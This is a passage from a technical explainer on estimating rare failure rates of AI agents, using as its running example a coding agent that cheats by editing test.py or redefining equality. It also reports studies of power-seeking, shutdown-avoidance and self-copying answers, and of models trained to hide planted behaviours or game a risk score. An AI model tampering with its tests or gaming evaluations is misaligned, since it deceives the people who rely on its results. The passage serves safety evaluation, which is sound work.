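| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 3.2% ± 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07% | 0.16% |

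For all three types of request, the hybrid's mean was closer to the reference than the means from steering and twisted sequential Monte Carlo. However, plain sampling would have been about as precise for disinformation and more precise for hate and harassment (last column). Weighted Ensemble appears to help with illegal goods, where harmful answers were ten times rarer, but five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well.

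### Changing the definition afterwards

If an evaluator discovers a new kind of exploit after sampling, Weighted Ensemble lets her apply the new definition to the old rollouts, because with their weights they still represent the target policy's distribution of behavior.

Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after a run, which raised the share of stories above it from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. From the old samples, the hybrid versions estimated the new rate to within about 2%, while steering and twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave estimates about 60% too low. Both methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories and undersampled the milder ones that now counted.

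The old rollouts are easy to reuse if the evaluator lowers the toxicity threshold, because stories become mildly toxic before they become very toxic. If she discovers an exploit unrelated to her progress score, the old rollouts will still give an unbiased estimate of its rate, but the estimate will probably be no more precise than one from plain sampling.

### Splitting inside the network

*Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, the method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applies splitting to a model's activations instead of its text. It aims to estimate how often a model outputs a particular rare token in Wu and Hilton's setting, where the input is random and the model always outputs its most likely next token.

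The model's choice of token depends on its final activation, a list of 512 numbers in the models tested. The algorithm collects activations from ordinary inputs, rescales them to remove correlations, and fits a simple distribution. It then draws samples from this distribution and runs adaptive splitting on them. The progress score is the target token's output minus the highest output for any other token, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. To refresh the copies, the algorithm makes random changes that tend towards more typical activations, and rejects any change that takes the score below the current level. After collecting the activations, the algorithm doesn't need to run the whole model again.

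The result is the probability of the event under the fitted distribution, which can differ from its probability under the model's real activations. The fit treats the 512 coordinates as independent and gives each one a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Estimates for rare events depend on those tails, and on one set of inputs, a mismatch between the fitted and real tails explained some severe underestimates. The sampler can also reach activations that no actual input produces.

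The tests covered events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, on models with one, two or four layers. Importance sampling over input text often returned zero for the rarest tokens. An older activation-based method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased than the older method, but its errors varied more from token to token, so which of the two is better depends on how heavily the loss function penalises underestimates. Splitting has not been tried on whole rollouts, where the event depends on many successive activations and on the environment's responses.

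### Rewriting one answer at a time

A Markov chain can also look for rare text directly, without levels. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* applies this approach to a small story-writing model and asks how often its stories are very hard to read. The chain starts with one story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new story has a higher reading-difficulty score s, the chain accepts it. Otherwise it accepts it with a probability that falls with the drop in score. Over many steps, this samples stories from

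biased probability of y ∝ π(y) · exp(b · s(y))

where b is the strength of the bias. The experiment raised b gradually through ten values, then combined the samples from all of them with some plain samples to recover the original distribution.

Using about 400 million generated tokens, this method reached scores that none of the 4.2 million plain stories reached. But its estimates for the most extreme scores were rough, and doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by nearly 100%.

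The chain also found a story in which a character's name turned into the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times. The formula scored this as advanced prose because it treats long words as difficult, and the model assigned the repetition a fairly high probability. A chain guided by a progress score for exploits could likewise find rollouts that score well without being close to an exploit. These would waste samples, but they would not bias the estimate as long as the judge makes the final decision about what counts as an exploit.

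Yang and colleagues later tested the method on events with known probabilities and got no hits on those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the chain's small steps, which make it hard to reach a group of outputs that has little in common with the current one. The same problem would arise with an exploit that can happen in several unrelated ways.

### Splitting the coding agent's exploit

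The coding agent's rollouts might have three natural stages: opening test.py, editing it, and passing the tests with the edited file. Suppose the agent opens the file in 1 in 10 rollouts, edits it in 1 in 1,000 of those, and passes the tests in 1 in 10 of the rollouts with an edit. The product is still 1 in 100,000, but the editing stage is much less likely than the other two.

| Stages | Relative error with 1,000 rollouts per stage | Plain rollouts for the same error |
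|---|---|---|
| Five equal stages of 1 in 10 | 21% | 2.2 million |
| Open (1 in 10), edit (1 in 1,000), pass (1 in 10) | about 100% | about 100,000 |
| Open (1 in 10), complain about the tests (1 in 30), edit (1 in 33), pass (1 in 10) | 28% | 1.3 million |

In the second row, almost all of the error comes from the editing stage. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 copies edits the file, which would make the estimate zero. The third row adds a stage in which the agent writes that the tests seem wrong. This helps only if the agent always writes this before it edits the file. Otherwise, the calculation leaves out the edits it makes without writing this first.

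Someone has to find these intermediate signs, because the judge gives only a yes or a no and cannot rank two honest rollouts by how close they came to an exploit. A model trained to predict exploits from unfinished rollouts could provide a score. But Yang and colleagues note that ordinary rollouts would provide only one positive example per 1/p attempts, which is one in every 100,000 for this agent.

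Copying an agent's rollout is also harder than copying text. The evaluator has to save the conversation, the files and any running programs, then restore them separately for each copy. If two copies share a database, one can change the data the other reads. If a restored program's network connection has expired, the agent may behave differently than it would have in an uninterrupted rollout. The policy also has to be random, since a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment would do the same thing in every copy. If all this works, the saving could be large. At Thaman's $5 to $50 per rollout, 5,000 rollouts would cost at most $25,000 to $250,000, compared with $11 million to $110 million for 2.2 million rollouts.

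Splitting suffers less than importance sampling when the evaluator overlooks a route to the exploit. In the earlier two-route example, where the agent redefines the equality operator nine times as often as it edits test.py, a proposal trained only on the edits needed two million rollouts for a 20% error, against 250,000 for plain sampling. Weighted Ensemble with the two bins described above, one for rollouts that have opened test.py and one for the rest, would need about 450,000. If the overlooked route begins after the checkpoint, half of the rollouts can still take it, so the evaluator loses only about half of the precision of plain sampling. But a small run can be just as misleading as before, because with 1,000 rollouts there is about a 96% chance that none redefines the operator, and the estimate will then be around a tenth of the true rate or less.

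Some exploits arrive in a single step. An agent may work honestly for an hour and then write a program that happens to exploit the check. Until then, its rollout looks like any other, so there is no reason to copy it rather than another. Splitting then does no better than plain sampling and may do worse, as the random bins did. Many early exploits in EleutherAI's experiment were probably of this kind, since the reasoning before them gave little or no warning. Internal representations might reveal an exploit earlier than the text does, as they did for toxic stories, but Liu and colleagues tested them only on stories and single answers, not on agents using tools.

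## Extrapolating from more common behaviour

The methods described so far return zero unless at least one sampled rollout contains an exploit. Extrapolation can give an estimate without one. The evaluator measures something more common, such as how close each task comes to triggering the exploit, and extends the trend to the exploit. This can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed, but the estimate depends on the trend continuing where the evaluator has no data.

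### Why extremes follow a few patterns

Engineers who design a sea wall to withstand the worst flood in 1,000 years may have only 100 years of records. They use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Its central result is about the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families.

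There are so few because the highest of 1,000 draws is also the highest of ten maxima, each from 100 draws. Taking the maximum of several maxima must therefore give the same shape again. If G(x) is the probability that a maximum falls below x, then for every whole number m there must be constants c and d such that

G(x)^m = G(c·x + d)

The left side is the probability that m independent maxima all fall below x. Only three families satisfy the equation, and they correspond to three kinds of tail:

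| Family | Tail | Example | Effect of ten times as many draws on the typical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Exponential, or similarly light | Exponential with mean 1 | Rises by 2.3 |
| Fréchet | Falls as a power | Chance of exceeding x is 1/x² | Grows 3.2-fold |
| Weibull | Ends at a limit | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Closes nine-tenths of the gap to 1 |

A companion result describes all the values above a high threshold u. For most smooth distributions, the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than t is roughly

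P(X > u + t, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the *generalised Pareto distribution*. The parameter σ sets its scale and ξ sets its shape. Positive ξ gives a power-law tail, and negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a limit. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−t/σ), so the logarithm of the probability falls in a straight line as t increases. An evaluator who trusts that line can extend it beyond her largest observation.

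The draws have to be independent, or nearly so, and come from one distribution. The tail also has to be smooth enough. The maximum of Poisson counts, for example, doesn't converge to any of the three families because the counts move in whole steps. The data must also lie far enough into the tail for the approximation to hold, and the theorems don't specify how far that is. As *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, estimators therefore use only the k largest of n observations, where k is much smaller than n, so even a large sample may contain little data about the tail.

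Exploits themselves have no tail to extend, since a rollout either contains one or doesn't. The evaluator needs a graded measurement.

### Forecasting the worst task

Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability p(x) of each query. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 looks the same as a harmless one in a single rollout, but it is much closer to failure than a query at 1 in a billion. They convert each probability to a score:

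ψ = −ln(−ln p(x))

The score rises with p(x) and has no upper limit, so a straight line fitted to the scores can never predict a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. If the highest scores have a Gumbel-type tail, then

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the worst of n queries, let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, and

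ln(1/n) = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

forecast probability = exp(−exp(−Q))

The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues justify this by a loose analogy with training, where a language model's loss (also a negative log probability) falls as a power of the training effort. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation.

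Suppose that the worst of 100 coding tasks has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, and the forecast continues at that pace:

| Number of tasks | −ln p for the worst task | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 (forecast) |
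| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 (forecast) |

The formula printed by Jones and colleagues subtracts b where it should add it. In this example, the printed version would change the forecast for 100,000 tasks from 1.7% to 99.6%.

The exploit rate is the average of p(x) over all tasks, not the highest elicitation probability. Averaging along the fitted line gives an exploit rate of about 1.3 in a million. More than nine-tenths of this comes from tasks rarer than 1 in 1,000, and over a quarter from tasks rarer than 1 in 100,000, so almost the whole estimate comes from the part of the line beyond the data.

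The slope is also uncertain. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the rate at which −ln p shrinks, when estimated from ten scores, has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example, that error alone would allow the forecast for 100,000 tasks to range from about 0.5% to 4%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. For each of 19 questions about chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. For each query, the researchers calculated the probability that the model under test would reply with a specific harmful sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model. They tested two Claude models and the base models behind them.

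Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average log error was 1.7, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

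The alternative method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, including those of typical queries. Its average log error was 2.4, and it underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. The table gives average log errors for this and other forecasts.

| Forecast | Straight line through top ten scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
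|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold that none had crossed in the evaluation | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned answer the likelier choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

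The last two rows come from two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them under about 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), written for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine. The errors in the highest probability are tiny partly because these probabilities were often large, which leaves little room for an error of several orders of magnitude. On questions where no prompt in the evaluation raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the log error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the normal distribution. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

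A coding agent can exploit its tests in many ways, so the probability of any single sentence can't represent them all. The evaluator would have to estimate each p(x) from repeated rollouts. Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 to 500 answers to each query and counting those that contained a key ingredient or step. Their forecasts had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest probability in the evaluation. In cases where the highest probability was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

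Those behaviours were common enough to show up in a few hundred answers. In the coding example, the worst of the 1,000 tasks has an exploit probability of only 1 in 10,000. Running 100 rollouts on each task would usually show no exploits on any of the top ten, leaving no data to fit. Those 100,000 rollouts would still cost $500,000 to $5 million, based on Thaman's estimates of agent costs. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping unpromising queries early and using importance sampling for the rest.

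Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for individual requests to predict the worst case among unseen requests. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), and the predictions from the first matched the second well. However, the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set, and with 25 rewordings per request, a random split would put versions of almost every request in both sets.

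### Kinds of task missing from the evaluation

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed where the errors in these forecasts come from. They divide the difference between the forecast and the highest score in deployment into three main terms:

forecast − actual ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The *rank term* is noise from fitting a line to a few random scores, and it tends to be positive when the fit uses ten scores. With 44 evaluation tasks and 891 deployment tasks, the average forecast would fit a deployment with about 2.7 times as many tasks, even if the tail were perfectly straight. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst query only 34% of the time.

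The *curvature term* arises when the true tail bends away from the line, and it can have either sign. The *occupancy term* arises when the deployment set contains a rare, high-risk kind of task that the evaluation set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) notes that in a mixture of two normal distributions, the wider one usually accounts for most of the tail. Suppose the scores of 1 task in 1,000 have three times the standard deviation of the other tasks' scores. Those few tasks produce about three-quarters of all scores that are more than four of the smaller standard deviations above the mean, yet a sample of 100 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

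An evaluation that misses a rare kind of task can greatly underestimate the exploit rate. Suppose that, in addition to the tasks in the worked example, 1 in 10,000 contains a contradictory test that makes the agent cheat every time. An evaluation of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing all of these. In that case, the fitted line would still forecast a highest elicitation probability of 1.7% among 100,000 tasks, although about ten of them would have a probability of 100%. The estimated exploit rate would be about 75 times too low, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution instead of a straight line can correct for a bend in the tail, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the fit contains no information about a kind of task absent from the evaluation.

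They also found large underestimates on real prompts. They took chatbot users' messages marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset and scored each one by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among another 2,050. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although it required only an eightfold extrapolation.

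Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to change the model. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and use the forecast's error as the training loss. This training could make the forecast accurate by making the model riskier, so their main method blocks updates that would directly raise a risk score. In one experiment, the model was supposed to keep a password secret, and optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. It reduced the error 14-fold for a controller that had to cross a grid without hitting rare traps.

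This approach doesn't solve the problem of an unknown exploit, because the training tasks included the rare attacks and traps. It also produces a different policy, so the new forecast doesn't apply to the original policy. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model might lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer continuations from each version of a larger model. The original revealed the password in 388 of its continuations and the retrained version in none.

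### Mixing in a less safe model

*Logit path extrapolation*, a method from 2026, extends a trend across models instead of tasks. It requires a second version of the target model that shows the behaviour often. The method mixes the two models' *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities:

mixed logits = α · (target model's logits) + (1 − α) · (less safe model's logits)

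The mixture is the less safe model at α = 0 and the target model at α = 1. The evaluator measures the rate of the behaviour at several values of α where it is common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the target model's rate. If 30% of rollouts show the behaviour at α = 0.4 and 3% at α = 0.6, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so the estimate for the target model is 0.03%.

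Long rollouts are less of a problem than in importance sampling because there are no weights to multiply. The procedure also works with any pass-or-fail check, including one on a conversation with several turns, so in principle it could estimate the average exploit rate over random tasks. However, the straight line is an empirical pattern, seen where the rate is below about 50%, and no theorem guarantees it.

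The published test used Qwen 3 4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, and a copy with its refusal direction removed, much like the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues. The tasks were harmful requests that the original model refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 rollouts, and the others produced none. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. It also did better than importance sampling, but the importance sampling in that comparison drew directly from the altered copy, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

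Success was measured by AUC, which tests how well the method ranks requests but gives little information about the accuracy of the estimated rates. The AUC would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too low. The 30-fold saving is therefore evidence that the method can identify the riskier tasks. An evaluator who needs to know whether to expect ten exploits a day or one a year would need a test of the estimates' log error.

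The less safe model may also fail in different ways from the target. The earlier agent edits test.py in 1 rollout in 100,000 and redefines the equality operator in 9 in 100,000. Suppose its less safe copy edits test.py half the time but redefines the operator only once in 100,000 rollouts. At the mixtures where exploits are common enough to measure, more than 99% of them will be edits to test.py. If the rate of those edits follows a straight line, the forecast for the target will be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. Redefining the operator becomes a significant share of exploits only near α = 1, where the evaluator has no data.

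Such differences occurred in EleutherAI's experiment with borrowed reasoning, where the donor model generally exploited the checks on purpose, while most of the target model's early exploits looked accidental.

One proposed remedy is to cap how much more likely any token can be under the mixture than under the target model. The less safe model's most common failure could then no longer crowd out the alternatives. If that model were trained to produce failures under this cap, it would have to use routes that are already fairly likely under the target. The method's developers replied that this idea is closer to importance sampling, since it is a way of choosing a proposal distribution. The cap would also have to be tight, since even small per-token increases compound over a long rollout.

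### Recombining a model's activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) extrapolated from a model's internal activations. They used random inputs and a target token that is very rarely the model's top choice, a setting that was later used to test activation-space splitting. They measured the true probabilities from about four billion samples but allowed each method only about 65,000, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

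Their main extrapolation method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations, from which it calculates its logits.
2. Rescale the activations to remove correlations, and find the direction in which the smallest change from the average would make the model choose the target token.
3. Split each activation into the part along this direction and the remainder.
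4. Combine every first part with every remainder, and calculate the share of the n² combinations that produce the target token.

For example, suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, each in a way that happens once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the token's probability is 1 in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly not include the token, but would contain six or seven unusual values of each part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, of which about 43 produce the token, matching the true rate. If the token depends on only one of the parts, recombining them gives no advantage over plain sampling.

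Wu and Hilton compared this with two kinds of importance sampling over the input text. One changed the probability of each input token separately, and the other used a Markov chain to account for interactions between tokens. The loss function, a variant of the Itakura–Saito divergence, penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates: an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

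| Method | Average loss, one-layer model | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the gap between the target's logit and the highest | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

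Importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition at every model size. Quadratic logit decomposition improved with many more samples, but levelled off while still performing worse than the importance sampling methods. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the method's assumption of independence. Removing correlations does not make two quantities independent, since uncorrelated quantities can still tend to be extreme together, or never be extreme together.

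The comparison also adjusted every method's estimates to reduce the loss, using the true probabilities of other tokens. This replaced importance sampling's frequent estimates of zero, which would otherwise have had an infinite loss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that an evaluator would not have these probabilities in practice. Quadratic logit decomposition, the older activation-based method that tended to overestimate in the comparison with splitting, overestimated most for the rarest tokens. The reference values for those tokens are somewhat noisy, because a token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in four billion samples.

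The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, is still interested in activation methods because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. This can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, the cryptographic function SHA-256 turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives its probability, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Developers could also use a similar estimate for a language model as a training target, to reduce the probability of a failure without first producing an example.

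The experiments estimate the probability of a single unwanted token, which Wu and Hilton acknowledge a filter could easily block, whereas a coding agent's exploit may take many actions that depend on the environment's responses. Recombining activations can reveal a failure caused by an unusual combination of ordinary features, even if that combination never occurred in the sample. But if an agent tampers with its tests only after recognising a particular contradiction, and no sampled input contains one, the method will have no activations associated with that recognition to recombine. The estimate will then leave out the exploit, however many combinations the method tries.

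## Searching for failures with an adversary

If no sampled task contains the contradiction that makes an agent tamper with its tests, an evaluator can use an *adversary* to search for such a task. An adversary is a program, often a trained model, that chooses the target policy's running conditions to make it fail. A good adversary needs only a tiny fraction of the rollouts that plain sampling needs to find a failure. But its success rate depends on how hard it searches, so that rate is not the policy's exploit rate.

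### When a search finds an exploit

Suppose an adversary finds a task on which the coding agent edits test.py in half of its rollouts. If the task could come from D, the exploit rate p is above zero. How far above depends on how often such tasks occur:

p ≥ Σ over found tasks D(x) · p(x)

If tasks with this flaw make up 1 in 50,000 of D, they alone contribute 1 in 100,000 to the exploit rate. If they make up 1 in 5 billion, they contribute 1 in 10 billion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that research on misbehaving models has been criticized for leaving this frequency unclear.

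The evaluator can measure p(x) by running the same task again. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find over 1,300 kinds of prompt that trigger strange or harmful replies in six open-weight models. They then sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs, and found rates from 1% to nearly 100%. New replies are needed because a search keeps prompts whose first reply happened to be bad, so counting that reply would inflate the rate.

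Measuring D(x) is harder, since users will almost never type the exact prompt that a search produced. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for categories of query broad enough to occur in real use. An evaluator could estimate both factors by counting how often a category appears in usage logs and testing queries drawn from it.

Searches also find the judge's mistakes. An early judge in *WeirdChat* counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label what the search found, then revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the human labels.

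### When a search finds nothing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that search methods generally cannot prove that a system has no failures. A search that finds nothing is evidence that no exploit exists only if it would probably have found one. The probability that a search finds an exploit when one exists is its *power*, which an evaluator can measure by planting exploits and checking how often the search finds them.

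Suppose she trains 20 copies of the coding agent, each with a different exploit that it uses in about 1 in 100,000 rollouts. A colleague who doesn't know what she planted runs the search on every copy and finds 18 of the 20 exploits. The search's estimated power is 90%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of 72%.

The same search then finds nothing in the real agent. If that agent had an exploit as easy to find as the planted ones, the search would miss it about 10% of the time, or 28% at the lower bound on its power. An evaluator who beforehand gave such an exploit a 50% probability should lower that to 9%, or to 22% using the lower bound. If the power were 20%, she could lower it only to 44%.

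Claiming with 95% confidence that no such exploit exists would require a miss rate of 5% or less. To demonstrate that miss rate, also with 95% confidence, the search would have to find all of 59 planted exploits. Repeating a weaker search helps if it misses exploits by chance, since three independent searches, each with 72% power, would all miss the same exploit only 2% of the time. But repeating it won't help if the method can never find exploits like the two it missed.

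The search's power depends on how hard the triggering conditions are to find, which may have little to do with the exploit rate. An agent that cheats whenever it sees an obvious contradiction may be easy to catch even if tasks containing one are extremely rare. But if an agent has a small chance of cheating on every task, the adversary has no triggering condition to look for. A search that finds no exploits supports an upper bound on p only if it has high power against every kind of exploit that could push the rate above that bound. Exploits that the evaluator plants to measure power may be easier to find than ones that arose in training.

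*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for measuring a search's power, with 14 kinds of planted behaviour that the models don't confess to when asked. The behaviours include excessive deference and secret political loyalties, so a search's power across all the models may differ from its power against reward exploits. A single success gives little information about power. For example, Anthropic published the transcript of an audit in which an agent worked out that a model had learned from invented research and false historical events. One success in one attempt gives a lower bound on power of only 5%, and less if the attempt was published because it succeeded.

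### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, built an adversary to estimate failure rates as well as find failures. They tested it on two kinds of simulated controller. One drove a car around a randomly shaped track and failed if the car hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid standing from a random starting pose and failed if the humanoid fell. The adversary could choose only the track for the first and the starting pose for the second.

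The adversary relies on a *failure predictor*, f(x), a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from starting state x. This probability is the same quantity as the elicitation probability of a task. Finding enough failures to train the predictor is difficult. The typical humanoid agent was trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes (rollouts) and then failed once in 110,000, so learning f from the agent's failures would have taken far more episodes than training the agent.

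Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on records from the training run, in which earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often. It learned to predict whether the agent failed, given the starting state, the stage of training and the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions. Its predictions can all be too high by the same large factor without doing any harm, because both the search and the estimate use only the relative risk of different starting states.

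The adversary draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this until the agent fails. The first row of the table gives the median across five agents.

| Episodes needed | Driving, plain sampling | Driving, with predictor | Humanoid, plain sampling | Humanoid, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, on average | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
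| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, 95% of the time | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Even a plain test of 300,000 episodes, longer than the humanoid's training run, would have had about a 7% chance of showing no failures. On average, finding a failure took 77 hours of computing by plain sampling and six minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler adversary, which replayed the starting poses that had caused failures during training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle all those poses but still failed from others.

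The predictor made finding a humanoid failure about 3,100 times more efficient, but estimating the failure rate only 34 times more efficient. An estimate has to account for every kind of pose from which the agent falls, whereas a search can keep returning to the riskiest kind.

### The square root of the risk

To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling over starting states. Let P(x) be the probability of starting state x in ordinary use, and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Each failure counts P(x)/q(x), so the variance depends on

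Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)]² · f(x) = Σ P(x)² · f(x) / q(x)

This sum is smallest when P(x)²·f(x)/q(x)² has the same value for every state. If two states had different values, moving a little probability to the one with the higher value would reduce the sum. The best proposal is therefore

q(x) ∝ P(x) · √f(x)

Drawing states in proportion to f(x) itself concentrates too heavily on the risky ones. Suppose the exploit probability is 0.9% for 1 in 1,000 coding tasks and about 1 in a million for the rest, so p is 1 in 100,000.

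| How the evaluator draws tasks | Share of rollouts on risky tasks | Rollouts for a 20% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| As in ordinary use | 0.1% | 2.5 million |
| In proportion to P(x) · f(x) | 90% | 2.5 million |
| In proportion to P(x) · √f(x) | 9% | 300,000 |

The second method is no better than plain sampling, and the two have equal variance whenever every task has some chance of an exploit. In this example, a tenth of the exploit rate comes from the ordinary tasks. The second method rarely runs them, so an exploit on one of them almost never appears and has a weight of about 10 when it does.

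The square root is needed because the adversary controls only the start of the rollout. If the starting state determined the outcome, f(x) would always be 0 or 1, and the square root would change nothing. In practice, the evaluator draws states from P and accepts each with probability √f(x). The rejected states take almost no compute because the agent never runs on them.

### When weaker agents fail differently

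If the final agent's failures look nothing like those of its earlier versions, the predictor will direct rollouts to the wrong tasks. For example, suppose early versions of a coding agent cheated on ambiguous tasks, which make up 1% of D, while the final agent cheats only on a few unambiguous ones. If the predictor gives ambiguous tasks a risk of 1% and all others 1 in 100 million, only 9% of rollouts go to unambiguous tasks. The evaluator then needs 11 times as many rollouts as with plain sampling, and a small evaluation will usually estimate a rate of zero.

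The exploits in EleutherAI's experiment changed during training from mostly accidental to mostly deliberate. But the predictor depends only on the risky tasks staying the same, so it can still work when the agent changes how it cheats on them.

Uesato and colleagues rely on two partial safeguards. Weaker agents usually lead the predictor to overestimate risk, and the humanoid predictor assigns higher risk to poses unlike its training data. They also suggest using half the rollouts for plain sampling and relying on that count if it includes several failures, so the total number of rollouts is at most double what plain sampling alone would need. This offers no protection when plain sampling finds no failures, which is the usual case for a rare exploit.

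The accuracy of their estimates suggests that the predictor covered the common kinds of failure in both simulations. They could check the accuracy only because they had also run 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes without the predictor.

### Adaptive stress testing

In *adaptive stress testing*, the adversary acts throughout the rollout, controlling disturbances that a simulator would normally draw at random, such as gusts of wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. Lee and colleagues developed the method for systems that nobody can make completely safe. A car can always crash if another driver swerves into its path at the last moment, so finding a likely crash is more useful than finding just any crash.

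The adversary looks for the sequence of disturbances x₁ to x_T with the highest probability among those that end in failure:

maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), provided that the system fails

The adversary learns to do this by reinforcement learning. At each step before the end, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of those probabilities. It also receives a large bonus if the system fails, or a penalty if it doesn't. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) describe a version in which the penalty is the closest distance to failure during the rollout. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the simulator can be a black box that returns only how likely the disturbances were and whether a failure occurred.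 Lee and colleagues also developed a variant that runs two systems side by side and looks for failures of one that the other avoids, which is useful for comparing a new version with an old one.

The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total probability of failure. Suppose an aircraft meets 20 gusts during a landing, each with a 10% chance of being strong, and crashes if at least five are strong. The most likely crash has exactly five strong gusts in a particular order and a probability of about 2 in a million. But five strong gusts can come in 15,504 orders, and the total probability of a crash is 4.3%.

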